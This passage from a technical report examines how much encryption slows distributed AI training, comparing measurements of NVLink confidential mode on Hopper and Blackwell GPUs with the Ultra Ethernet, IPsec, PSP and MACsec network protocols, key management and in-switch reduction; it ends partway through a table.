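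In tests of six small models trained with data parallelism on four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average with encryption as without it. The image model ResNet-50 took 3.29 times as long, and GPT-2-XL, the largest version of a language model from 2019, took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long.

The difference between the models comes mostly from the number of messages. In each of the 2(n−1) rounds of a ring all-reduce among n GPUs, every GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another, so each all-reduce requires

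4(n−1)

encryptions and decryptions per GPU. During the backward pass, the training software starts an all-reduce whenever it has collected a set amount of gradients. ResNet-50 needed 5 all-reduces per step and GPT-2-XL needed 142. On four GPUs that makes 60 operations for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL. GPT-2-XL also had little computation to set against them, because only one training example at a time fitted in each GPU's memory. Without encryption, its all-reduces had taken at most 2.6% of the step.

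The figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast the emulated encryption ran. GPT-2-XL's gradients take up about 6 GB. In a ring of four, each GPU sends 9 GB and receives 9 GB per step, so its encryption programs process 18 GB. An unencrypted step took 0.2 to 0.8 s for the tested models on two GPUs, and somewhat longer on four. Encryption made the step 41.6 times as long, adding at least 8 s, so the programs processed at most about 2 GB/s. With Blackwell's hardware encryption switched on, Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s at 510 GB/s, over 200 times as fast.

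Hardware encryption is faster than the emulation because its circuits encrypt the data as it enters the link. The emulation encrypted each chunk before sending it and decrypted it afterwards, in separate steps that used the same processing units as the training. Computing the tags slowed it further because the calculation has to run stage by stage. Lee and colleagues reduced this delay by splitting messages into many pieces, each with its own tag, but could not eliminate it.

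On a single H100, training times under the emulation matched those in real confidential mode to within 1.3% on average for the language models and 16% for ResNet-50. Because a single GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with, this check covered only the encryption between CPU and GPU. It did not test the much larger overhead of encryption between GPUs.

The most useful part of Lee and colleagues' study is their remedy, which was to have the software collect more gradient data before it starts an all-reduce. Larger messages take longer to encrypt, but there are fewer of them. The last column of the table multiplies the number of transfers by the relative time each one takes.

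| Data per all-reduce | Transfers per step | Cost per transfer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

The best setting cut the cost of encryption by 90%. With it, GPT-2-XL took 1.62 times as long as without encryption on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. (The four-GPU results do not quite agree with one another. Lee and colleagues report that the new setting made encrypted training 7.31 times faster, which would turn a factor of 41.6 into 5.7, not 3.03.)

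The slowdown was even smaller with sharded data parallelism. Training GPT-2-XL on two GPUs took 21% longer, with five collectives per step instead of 142. Sharding normally sends more bytes, so in this emulation the number of messages mattered more than their total size. These results are a reason for caution about adding encryption in software to GPUs whose links lack it, but they are a poor guide to how much encryption slows training on Blackwell.

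### Training with encryption in hardware

Both company studies timed training on servers with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models. The first is a dense model with 41 billion parameters, split across all eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. They trained it once with bf16, the usual 16-bit number format, and once with FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up the calculations. The second is a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, spread over the GPUs with expert parallelism.

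Verma and Drean instead fine-tuned two existing models, training them further on new data. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Asad and Grunseid report the increase in step time, while Verma and Drean report the loss of throughput. The table shows both measures for each run.

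| Study | Training run | GPUs | NVLink encrypted? | Throughput lost | Step longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Dense 41B, bf16 | 8 B200 | Yes | 12% | 13% |
| Same | Dense 41B, FP8 | 8 B200 | Yes | 19% | 24% |
| Same | Mixture-of-experts 43B | 8 B200 | Yes | 10% | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full | 8 B300 | Yes | 21% | 27% |
| Same | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | Yes | 30% | 42% |
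| Same | Gemma 4 31B, full | 8 H200 | No | 18% | 22% |
| Same | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | No | 32% | 48% |

LoRA lost more speed than full fine-tuning on both kinds of GPU. Verma and Drean explain that LoRA requires less computation per step but nearly as many commands and exchanges, so the fixed delay for each takes up a larger share of the time. If the loss depended only on the volume of gradients, LoRA would have lost less, because it has far fewer gradients to exchange.

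The models and training software differ between the studies, so the table does not show that a B300 loses more than a B200. Verma and Drean also ran each setup only once in each mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. A difference of a few percentage points between two rows could therefore be chance, but the gap between 10% and 30% is much too large to be.

### Is encrypted communication the whole cost?

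The measurements do not support Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that the loss in training comes entirely from encrypted collectives and is a hardware floor that software cannot lower. If the loss came only from encrypted collectives, developers could predict it from a run's communication alone.

Asad and Grunseid's bandwidth figures limit how much of the slowdown slower links can explain. An all-reduce takes 18.6% longer at 156 GB/s than at 185 GB/s, so a training step would take 18.6% longer if it consisted only of all-reduces, and less than that if it included any computation. The FP8 run took 24% longer. The printed bandwidth loss of 10% would explain even less, since it allows for a slowdown of only 11%, which is less than the bf16 run's 13%. Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth on four GPUs and trained on eight, so the loss in training could have been greater. But even the largest loss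 in any of their link tests, 18.3%, allows for a slowdown of only 22%.

The other two runs stay within the limit only if exposed all-reduces make up 71% of the bf16 step and exposed all-to-alls make up 76% of the mixture-of-experts step. In measurements on an older server with A100 GPUs, communication took less than about 10% of the time. Faster GPUs spend a larger share of their time on communication, but 71% would still be surprising over NVLink.

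In the two dense runs, confidential mode added 1.85 s to the bf16 step and 3.5 s to the FP8 step. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 loses more because it shortens the step, so the same communication takes up a larger share of it. But the FP8 step was longer even without confidential mode, at 14.5 s compared with 13.95 s for bf16. And if both runs exchange the same data, encrypting it should add the same number of seconds to each. Something other than the volume of encrypted data must account for the extra 1.65 s in the FP8 run.

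Slower commands are one possible explanation for the 1.65 s. FP8 training converts the inputs of each matrix multiplication to 8-bit numbers, which can take extra GPU programs. At 31 µs per command, 53,000 additional commands would account for the time. The speed of the GPUs implies that a step handles roughly 280,000 tokens. If the model has 60 layers and processes 4,096 tokens at a time, 53,000 commands come to 13 per layer for each small batch. That is plausible if the programs are so short that the GPU has to wait for each command.

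The delay per exchange could also matter, depending on whether it occurs once at the start of an exchange or with every message. Neither study tested this. Under the same assumptions, tensor parallelism requires about 16,800 all-reduces per step. An extra 11 µs per all-reduce would add 0.2 s to each step, while an extra 11 µs in each of its 14 rounds would add 2.6 s, more than the whole loss of the bf16 run.

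A slower CPU may also have contributed, because switching on confidential mode encrypts the CPU's memory too, and both studies switched the two together. Programs may have waited for copies that normally run in the background. On Blackwell, confidential mode also turns off in-switch reduction, the summing of data inside the NVLink switches. Yin and Wang measured 8.8% less GPU memory bandwidth in a test that read and wrote 1 GB on a B300, although Asad and Grunseid consider GPU memory unaffected.

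The strongest evidence against the claim is that Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18% and 32% on Hopper H200 GPUs without NVLink encryption. Those losses must come from commands, copies, the CPU and the set-up of exchanges. Blackwell's link encryption may add to them, but turning it off would probably not recover most of the loss.

Breaking down the time spent in each training step would settle the question, but confidential mode disables the tools that record what a GPU is doing, because their records could reveal the protected data. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps encryption on and re-enables the GPU's performance counters. Running the same training job in that mode, with bf16 and then FP8, would show how much time goes to collectives and how much to waiting for the CPU.

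### What NVIDIA promises

On its Blackwell page, NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput performance" compared with unencrypted modes. The passage covers both training and inference (using a finished model to answer requests), but it includes no measurements for either.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* contains measurements only for inference. On B300 GPUs, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput in 14 settings with different prompt lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests. Only two settings reached the headline figure of 98% of normal performance. The tests used serving software modified for confidential mode. For racks of 72 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" in *Confidential AI Solutions* but gives no figures.

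Confidential.ai and Tinfoil sell confidential computing, so they also have a commercial interest in low figures. Yet they report performance losses of 10–32% in training, far more than NVIDIA's "nearly identical" suggests. Their inference results are closer to NVIDIA's. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% for a large mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs with suitable software, and 14% when the answers were short. NVIDIA's claim holds for some kinds of inference, but the published training results contradict it.

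### Reducing the loss

Most tests of remedies used inference, so the remedies' benefit in training is less certain. The simplest remedy is to send fewer commands. NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of GPU programs as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then starts with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tried this with a test program that imitates text generation and normally needs 181 commands per step. When the CPU sent the commands one by one, a step took 6.36 ms in confidential mode and 2.64 ms without it. With a CUDA graph, the times were 2.59 and 2.50 ms. This method suits training, which repeats the same operations at every step. It is harder to use with mixture-of-experts models, because a recorded sequence works best with fixed sizes and the number of tokens for each expert keeps changing.

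Larger batches give the GPU more to compute for every command and exchange. When Verma and Drean ran the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, confidential mode more than doubled the time per token for a single request with a short prompt, but added only 49% with 32 requests and long prompts. In training, a larger batch reduces the bandwidth loss per token for data parallelism, where the gradients stay the same size, but not for tensor parallelism, where the activations grow with the batch. Developers also can't enlarge batches freely, because memory is limited and the size of the full batch affects how well the model learns.

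Collecting more gradients before each all-reduce avoids that problem because it doesn't change the batch. The best amount to collect on Blackwell will probably be smaller than the 430 MB in Lee and colleagues' emulation, because hardware encryption greatly reduces the overhead of each message, and waiting to collect more data leaves less of the backward pass to overlap with the transfer.

Less tensor parallelism means fewer all-reduces on the critical path. In inference with a mixture-of-experts model, Asad and Grunseid cut the throughput loss from encryption from about 3% to 1.5% by splitting each layer over four GPUs instead of eight, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Training needs much more memory, which leaves less room to reduce tensor parallelism. Asad and Grunseid recommend replacing tensor parallelism with expert parallelism for inference, but this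 may not help training much either. Their mixture-of-experts training run used expert parallelism and still took 11% longer with encryption, close to the 13% increase for the dense model.

Software can also keep slow copies from holding up the GPU. In a single-GPU inference test with unmodified software, confidential mode reduced throughput by 34–39% because the program stopped after every token to copy the result to the CPU. Moving that copy to a separate thread, along with a few other changes, reduced the loss to under 1% in a test with another model. A training program that copies measurements back to the CPU after every operation could benefit in the same way. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 to 8.4 s by opening several encrypted channels to the GPU in parallel. Faster loading would shorten restarts after failures, which are frequent in long training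 runs.

The bounce buffer may eventually disappear. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a standard that lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, if the CPU, the GPU and their software all support it. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support the standard, but they expect it to speed up copies. If the network card supports it too, they also expect it to allow direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, which confidential mode now blocks. The standard would not reduce the bandwidth loss from encryption on NVLink.

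## What does encryption cost on the network between servers?

NVLink encryption protects data only while it travels over NVLink. Gradients and tokens bound for GPUs that NVLink doesn't connect leave through a network card and cross the cables and switches of the scale-out network, which needs its own encryption. The overhead depends largely on where that encryption runs.

### Why software is too slow

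*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that one processor core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. A server with eight 400 Gb/s network cards can send 400 GB/s, so sending alone would take

400 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 29 cores.

Decrypting incoming data at the same rate would take another 29 cores. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would need more than 1,000 such cores to encrypt everything it can send over the scale-out network.

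These are low estimates, because a core reaches 13.9 GB/s only with large blocks of data. Asad and Grunseid found that a 4 KB transfer needed about eight times as much encryption work per byte as a 64 MB transfer, because setting up the cipher takes a few microseconds whatever the size. Network packets typically carry 4 KB or less. Software encryption would also remove the main benefit of RDMA, because the network card could no longer take data straight from GPU memory. A processor would have to encrypt the data first.

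Researchers found the same problem on much slower networks. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2019), Naser, Gavahi and colleagues added encryption to MPI, the standard way for programs on supercomputers to exchange messages. They tested four encryption libraries over 10 Gb/s Ethernet and 40 Gb/s InfiniBand. Even the fastest library slowed single transfers over InfiniBand considerably, although the slowdown was smaller when several transfers ran at once.

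Network hardware can instead encrypt packets as they pass through it. In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, which uses the network card to encrypt and authenticate RDMA traffic. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) names sRDMA as one of the models for the security layer of Ultra Ethernet, a new kind of network for AI and supercomputing.

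### Where each protocol encrypts

MACsec encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. The device at one end encrypts everything after the Ethernet addresses, and the device at the other end decrypts it. Someone who taps the cable can't read the contents, but every switch along the route decrypts them, so an attacker who controls a switch can read or change them. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, operators use MACsec mainly for direct connections and for links between data centers.

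IPsec works end to end, meaning the sending server or its network card encrypts each packet's contents and only the receiving end decrypts them. The encryption also hides the port numbers that switches use to spread RoCE traffic over parallel paths, so packets between two servers may all take the same path. Google's PSP avoids this by putting an unencrypted header with a port number in front of the encrypted part.

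The Ultra Ethernet specification, published by a consortium of more than 100 companies (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025), defines a form of RDMA with an optional security layer that encrypts data from one network card to the other. The switches need no keys, and the design treats them as untrusted. The most secure setting encrypts everything after the short security header, leaving only the fields for delivery and load balancing readable. Operators can leave more of the headers readable for debugging.

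All four protocols require Ethernet or IP, so none of them protects RDMA traffic on an InfiniBand network.

Because switches take no part in the encryption, receivers can't authenticate congestion signals from them. Switches signal congestion by marking packets. An authentication tag that covered those marks would fail whenever a switch changed them, so Ultra Ethernet leaves them unprotected. A congested switch may also trim a packet, cutting off its contents and forwarding only the headers so that the receiver can quickly ask for the data again. Trimming removes the tag as well, so the receiver can't verify the headers. The specification allows trimmed packets to influence congestion control but not to open a connection or change any data. A hostile switch can therefore slow a training run with false signals, much as it could by dropping packets, but it can't tamper with the gradients unnoticed.

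### What the extra bytes and the delay cost

Each protocol adds a header and a 16-byte AES-GCM tag to every packet. Ultra Ethernet's header takes 12 bytes, or 16 if it includes a separate number for the sender. The table shows the added bytes as a fraction of the payload, the data the packet carries. The IPsec figure is for transport mode, which keeps the original IP header instead of adding a second one.

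| Protocol | Where network devices handle data in the clear | Bytes added | 4,096-byte payload | 256-byte payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Both ends and every switch | 24 or 32 | 0.6–0.8% | 9–13% |
| IPsec | The two ends | 36 | 0.9% | 14% |
| PSP | The two ends | 40 | 1.0% | 16% |
| Ultra Ethernet | The two ends | 28 or 32 | 0.7–0.8% | 11–13% |

The actual loss is slightly smaller because packets already have other headers. An unencrypted RoCE v2 packet takes up about 80 bytes on the cable besides its payload, so PSP makes a packet with 256 bytes of data 12% longer rather than 16%.

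Training traffic consists mostly of full packets. When each of 64 GPUs sends 50 MB of activations in an all-to-all exchange, the 0.8 MB for each partner fills about 190 packets of 4,096 bytes. At that packet size, PSP encryption would leave 99% of the bandwidth. If exposed communication makes up 20% of the training step and bandwidth determines how long that communication takes, the step would take 0.2% longer. Under the same assumptions, the 13% bandwidth loss measured on NVLink would make the step 3% longer.

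Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that none of these protocols is sufficient alone. Using MACsec and Ultra Ethernet encryption together would add up to 64 bytes per packet, or 1.6% of a full packet's payload. It would also prevent someone who taps a cable from reading the IP addresses that show which servers are exchanging data.

The added delay is harder to calculate, because it depends on the circuits in each product. The security chapter of the Ultra Ethernet specification sets no limit on it. The receiver should not release any data until it has checked the cipher's tag, which is at the end of the packet, so it has to wait for the whole packet to arrive. At 400 Gb/s, this takes less than 0.1 µs for a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. The encryption and decryption circuits also add some delay.

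If encryption and decryption together add 1 µs per message, the 240 all-to-alls in a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers would take 0.24 ms longer in total, assuming each incurs the delay once. A ring all-reduce among 1,024 GPUs has 2,046 rounds, so it would take about 2 ms longer. MACsec repeats the delay on every cable. A path through three switches crosses four cables, so each packet is encrypted and decrypted four times instead of once.

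### Why all-to-all needs so many keys

With a separate key for each direction of each pair in an all-to-all, n endpoints need

n(n−1) keys,

which is close to n² for large groups. Each network card must store the keys for everything it sends and receives, or 2(n−1) in total.

With PSP, a receiver doesn't have to store a key for every connection, because it can calculate each one from a single primary key of its own, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium. The sender doesn't have that primary key, so it still has to obtain and store one key per connection. Ultra Ethernet instead gives every member of a group the same key, from which both senders and receivers can calculate the other keys.

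| Endpoints | Keys in the whole network, one per direction | Stored per card, separate keys | Stored per card, PSP | Stored per card, group key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,032 | 126 | 64 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 2,046 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 199,998 | 100,000 | 1 |

The table assumes one connection per pair and leaves out the second key that a card holds while keys are changing.

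Memory is not a serious obstacle for one expert-parallel group, since 126 keys of 32 bytes each take up 4 KB. For 100,000 endpoints, the keys alone would take up 6.4 MB per card, and an IPsec record also includes counters and addresses. Programs often open several connections between the same two machines, which multiplies these figures. A card slows down sharply when its internal memory overflows, as happened in the test by Wang and colleagues.

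Setting up the keys also takes time. If 1,024 endpoints all communicate with one another and each pair agrees on its own key, the job needs more than 500,000 key exchanges before it can start. With a group key, a central manager only has to deliver one key to the 1,024 endpoints. Either setup has to be repeated whenever a job restarts on different machines.

### How Ultra Ethernet derives a key

In Ultra Ethernet, a secure domain is a group of endpoints that share a key, and it can cover one training job or several. The specification describes three ways to use the group key. The one for distributed computing, called cluster mode, gives each sender its own key. The hexadecimal values below come from the specification's example for a sender with the address 192.168.42.1.

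1. The manager gives every card in the domain the same 256-bit group key.
2. The sender numbers each packet. The number consists of a 16-bit epoch, which the manager sets, and a 48-bit counter, which goes up by one with every packet. In the example, the epoch is 1DC0 and the counter is 74E500000023.
3. The card takes the first 16 bits of the counter, 74E5, as a rekey number. This number changes after about 4.3 billion packets, and the sender's key changes with it.
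4. The card joins a fixed label, a zero byte, the epoch, the rekey number, the sender's address and the length of the result. Together they take up 15 bytes. A further byte, set to 1, 2 or 3, brings the total to 16 bytes, the size of one AES block.
5. The card processes the three versions of this block with the group key, using a function called AES-CMAC. Each run produces 128 bits that nobody can predict without the group key. Two of the results form the sender's 256-bit key, and 96 bits of the remaining one become a mask.
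6. The sender's address and the packet number together form a 96-bit value that must never occur twice with the same key. The card combines this value with the mask, to hide it from attackers, and passes it to AES-GCM with the sender's key. AES-GCM encrypts the packet and produces the tag.
7. The receiver reads the address and packet number from the packet, looks up the group key and does the same calculation. It arrives at the same key and mask, checks the tag and decrypts the data.

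The two sides never have to negotiate a key. Calculating it also adds little work for large packets. Encrypting 4,096 bytes takes 256 AES block operations, and calculating the key takes three more, which adds 1.2%. For a 256-byte payload, which takes 16 operations, those three add 19%. A sender can avoid most of this work by keeping its key until the epoch or rekey number changes. A receiver in an all-to-all gets packets from many senders, so it must either store their keys for a while or calculate them again.

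Both sides have to derive the key in the same way. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) list a correction to the pseudocode for this step, which now matches the reference implementation. A card that followed the old pseudocode literally could derive a different key and be unable to exchange encrypted data with other cards. The current version of the specification, 1.0.3, dates from July 2026.

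In direct mode, the simplest of the three, all members encrypt with the group key itself. In client-server mode, a server derives a different key for each client, so clients cannot read one another's traffic. This mode suits a service with many customers better than a training run, where every GPU may need to exchange data with every other.

### Changing keys during a run

AES-GCM is secure only for a limited number of packets per key. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* puts the limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on assumptions about the attacker. A 400 Gb/s card that sends full packets without a break reaches the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes. Training runs last weeks, so the cards have to change keys without stopping.

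In cluster mode, the rekey number can trigger key changes without any message from the manager. With the example settings, a card sending at full speed would switch keys about every six minutes. If the stricter limit applied, the operator would have to choose settings that change the key more often.

The manager can also replace the group key itself. Each card has two slots for group keys. The manager puts the new key in the free slot, the senders switch to it, and the receivers accept both keys for a transition period. This doesn't interrupt traffic if it works, but if a card misses the change, the others will eventually drop its packets. The card will resend them until the connection times out, and every GPU that needs its data will wait.

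Both ends must close an encrypted connection after about two billion packets and open a new one, to prevent an attacker from recording packets and sending them again later. A 400 Gb/s card running at full speed reaches that limit in about three minutes. Opening the new connection securely may take one extra round trip, which Broadcom (2026) puts at under 15 µs for scale-out networks. Even if all computation stopped during that round trip, the lost time would be negligible.

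The protection against forgery could do more damage. Each card counts the packets that fail the tag check. When the count passes a threshold, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires the card to drop all packets in that domain and alert the manager, so that an attacker can't keep guessing tags. But an attacker who can insert enough forged packets into the network could trigger this rule deliberately, cutting off a card and halting the run. Operators therefore have to weigh both risks when they set the threshold.

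### What a shared key gives up

Any card with the group key can calculate the keys of all other members. An attacker who extracts the group key from one card can therefore decrypt recorded traffic from the whole domain and forge packets from any member. With separate keys for each pair of cards, the attacker would get only that card's traffic. According to the specification, members of the same domain have no cryptographic protection from one another.

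The keys stay in a trusted part of the network card, so breaking into an ordinary program on a server does not reveal them. That protection may not hold against an intruder with full control of the server, because the specification's threat model excludes attacks on the privileged software that assigns security settings. Even without extracting a key, such an intruder could use the card to send and receive traffic as a legitimate member of the domain. Smaller domains limit the damage, and giving each job its own domain keeps a stolen key from exposing other jobs.

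Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, propose bringing the same approach to a successor of IPsec's packet format. Their text is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and is still work in progress. "Stateless" means that a device calculates the key for each packet instead of storing one for every connection. The calculation has the form

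data key = KDF(master secret, label, context, length),

where KDF stands for key derivation function. The context includes the group, the device or connection, and the epoch. If both directions use the same secret, it must also include the direction, so that they don't end up with the same key.

The draft, which lists AI clusters among its uses, divides a cluster into several trusted areas, each with its own keys. A network processor at the edge of an area decrypts outgoing data and encrypts it again with the key for the next area. This limits how much of the cluster a stolen key exposes, but the edge processors hold keys for more than one area and may handle unencrypted data, which makes them attractive targets. Xia and colleagues warn operators to consider how much traffic a stolen root key would expose. They also leave the problem of repeated packets partly unsolved, because a receiver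 that keeps no record of past traffic cannot recognize a packet it has already accepted.

### Line-rate promises

Manufacturers often describe encryption as running at line rate, meaning that it keeps up with the link. Rambus, which designs circuits for other companies to build into their chips, offers an encryption circuit for Ultra Ethernet. According to the company's page, *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)*, the circuit derives keys and encrypts packets at up to 1.6 Tb/s. At that speed, a full packet passes about every 21 nanoseconds. Semiconductor Engineering's article on the same product, *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, repeats the figure without any test results.

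The figure is plausible, since AES-GCM can encrypt many blocks in parallel, and the added bytes reduce throughput by only about 1% for full packets. But a circuit could run at line rate and still add a microsecond to every packet, or slow down when an all-to-all brings in packets from hundreds of senders with different keys. Inside servers, NVIDIA's promise of "nearly identical" throughput was far too optimistic for training. Heer and colleagues' encrypting network card ran at 100 Gb/s, a sixteenth of the speed Rambus advertises.

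This section's estimates, about 0.2% for the extra bytes and a little more for delay, were calculated, not measured in training runs. A convincing test would run the same job on many servers with network encryption on and off, and record both the average and the slowest all-to-all times. It would also include a key change, because a card that failed to change keys in sync with the others would hardly affect average throughput until it stopped the whole job.

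### Why confidential mode blocks direct transfers

Encryption in the network card does not protect data from the server's operator, because the card receives the data unencrypted and the operator controls the card. GPUs in confidential mode therefore do not let network cards read their memory. If they did, the operator could use the card to copy the model's parameters and send them anywhere.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode disables GPUDirect RDMA. Data for another server has to go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. It passes through an encrypted bounce buffer between each CPU and GPU.

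Without further hardware support, the network card can only read memory that the operator can read as well. The software in the confidential virtual machine has to decrypt what the GPU sent and encrypt it again before handing it to the card. The receiving server does the same in reverse. Each byte therefore requires two operations by a processor core on each side. For eight GPUs sending and receiving at 400 Gb/s each, that adds up to

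4 × 400 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 115 cores per server.

Current software uses far fewer cores than that. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried about 10 GB/s, because only about one core at a time worked on the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads, copies to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. In another of their tests, copies to the GPU reached 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode and 51.6 GB/s without it.

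These measurements did not include transfers between servers, but they allow a rough estimate. A 400 Gb/s network card can send 50 GB/s, so a path limited to 10 GB/s can use only a fifth of the card's bandwidth.

| Path | Bandwidth | Time to send 448 MB of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer at 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 9 ms |
| Detour, at the usual rate of the encrypted path | 10 GB/s | 45 ms |
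| Detour, at the slowest measured rate | 3.5 GB/s | 128 ms |

If exposed communication makes up 20% of a step, reducing the bandwidth to a fifth makes the step 80% longer. For the DeepSeek-V3 setup on Hopper servers, where all-to-alls took 40–60% of training time before optimization, the step would take 2.6 to 3.4 times as long. The true slowdown could be larger, because the estimate ignores the delay each copy adds and because transfers that computation used to hide would become exposed. It could also be smaller with different software, since opening several encrypted channels to the same GPU, as Yin and Wang did to load a model, might speed up the detour.

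The detour is likely to slow transfers far more than any of the network protocols. For now, developers who train across several such servers can either encrypt traffic in the network cards and keep direct transfers, or use confidential mode and accept a much slower network. The first option protects the data from taps and hostile switches but not from the operator.

A standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, where TEE stands for trusted execution environment) may eventually replace the bounce buffer, and could also remove the need for this choice. It lets a confidential virtual machine accept both a GPU and a network card into its protected area. If both devices support TDISP, the card can again read GPU memory directly. If the card also performs Ultra Ethernet encryption, the data would be unencrypted only inside the GPUs and the network cards.

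The two standards cover separate parts of this path. Ultra Ethernet's security layer begins and ends in the network card, and its specification leaves the connection to TDISP to manufacturers. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* presents the two as parts of a complete solution. With the two combined, the model's owner would also have to trust the network card, since a flaw in its firmware could expose everything that passes through it.

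## Can a switch add up numbers it cannot read?

In the all-reduces described so far, the GPUs do the additions and the switches only pass data along. Many switches can also do the additions, which makes an all-reduce faster. But ordinary end-to-end encryption hides the numbers from the switch, so it can't add them. Operators therefore have to give up the faster all-reduce, trust the switch with the unencrypted numbers, or use a cipher that allows adding encrypted numbers.

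### What the switch saves

NVIDIA offers in-switch reduction on two kinds of network. NVLink SHARP (NVLS) works in the NVLink switches that connect GPUs directly, and SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) works in the InfiniBand switches between servers. Each GPU sends its block of data to the switch once. The switch adds the blocks position by position and returns the total to every GPU.

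In a ring all-reduce of M bytes of gradients across n GPUs, each GPU sends 2(n−1)/n × M bytes. With in-switch reduction, each GPU sends M bytes regardless of n. The table compares the two for M = 256 MB.

| GPUs | Sent per GPU, ring | Sent per GPU, in-switch | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 MB | 256 MB | 0% |
| 4 | 384 MB | 256 MB | 33% |
| 8 | 448 MB | 256 MB | 43% |
| 72 | 505 MB | 256 MB | 49% |

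If bandwidth is the only limit, an all-reduce among eight GPUs becomes 1.75 times as fast. The data also makes one trip to the switch and back instead of going through 14 consecutive rounds, which matters most for small blocks. Verma and Drean point out that the GPUs also no longer do the additions, so more of their processing units are free for training.

The available measurements come from older systems. In *Advancing Performance with NVIDIA SHARP In-Network Computing*, NVIDIA reports five times the all-reduce performance on Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas, with first-generation SHARP, which ran on 100 Gb/s switches and handled small messages. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) cites earlier studies in which in-network computing cut delays by a factor of 3 to 18 and improved performance by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5. A ring all-reduce sends less than twice as much data as in-switch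 reduction, so sending less data can't by itself explain the larger gains. For blocks as large as a model's gradients, a gain of up to a factor of two is more realistic.

### Why ordinary encryption prevents it

AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits and flips each bit of the data that lines up with a 1 in the stream. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the bits back.

Suppose GPU A wants to send the number 3, or 0011 in binary, and its stream is 0101. It flips each bit where the stream has a 1 and sends 0110, which is 6. GPU B wants to send 5, or 0101, and its stream is 1001, so it sends 1100, which is 12. The switch adds 6 and 12 to get 18, but four bits can only hold numbers up to 15, so it keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 2. Flipping the bits back with A's stream gives 7, using B's stream gives 11, and using both gives 14, but the correct sum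 is 8. The receivers would also reject the result because the authentication tags would not match it.

### What Hopper and Blackwell protect

In Blackwell's confidential mode, the NVLink switches are outside the trusted area. Verma and Drean explain that the mode therefore turns off multicast, the switch function that in-switch reduction depends on. NVIDIA's software instead uses a ring or tree in which the GPUs exchange encrypted data and do the additions themselves.

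The change also affects programs that use multicast for only part of their work. Some GPU programs combine an all-reduce with the next calculation, and without multicast the two may run as slower, separate steps. NVIDIA changed one such program in SGLang, a system for running trained models, to use ordinary shared GPU memory instead of multicast.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode keeps in-switch reduction. It puts the switches inside the trusted area and leaves NVLink unencrypted, so the switches can read and add the data. According to NVIDIA, attestation, in which hardware proves its identity and configuration to the customer, also covers the switches.

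Both modes keep the operator's software away from the data, but only Blackwell's protects against someone who taps NVLink or manipulates a switch. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, an attacker tapping Hopper's links would need special equipment, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. Nertney and Mandakolathur say neither generation's confidential mode is meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks." Hopper's compromise is reasonable for a developer who controls the building but riskier on rented servers, where the operator has physical access and plenty of time.

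### Why dense models lose more

Turning off in-switch reduction doesn't slow an all-to-all, because every piece of data has a different destination and there is nothing to add. The table gives estimated times for one collective among eight Blackwell GPUs, with 50 MB of activations per GPU. The estimates assume that the links run at their full 900 GB/s in each direction and that encryption reduces this by the 11% Verma and Drean measured for large transfers.

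| | Switch adds, no encryption | GPUs add, no encryption | GPUs add, encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
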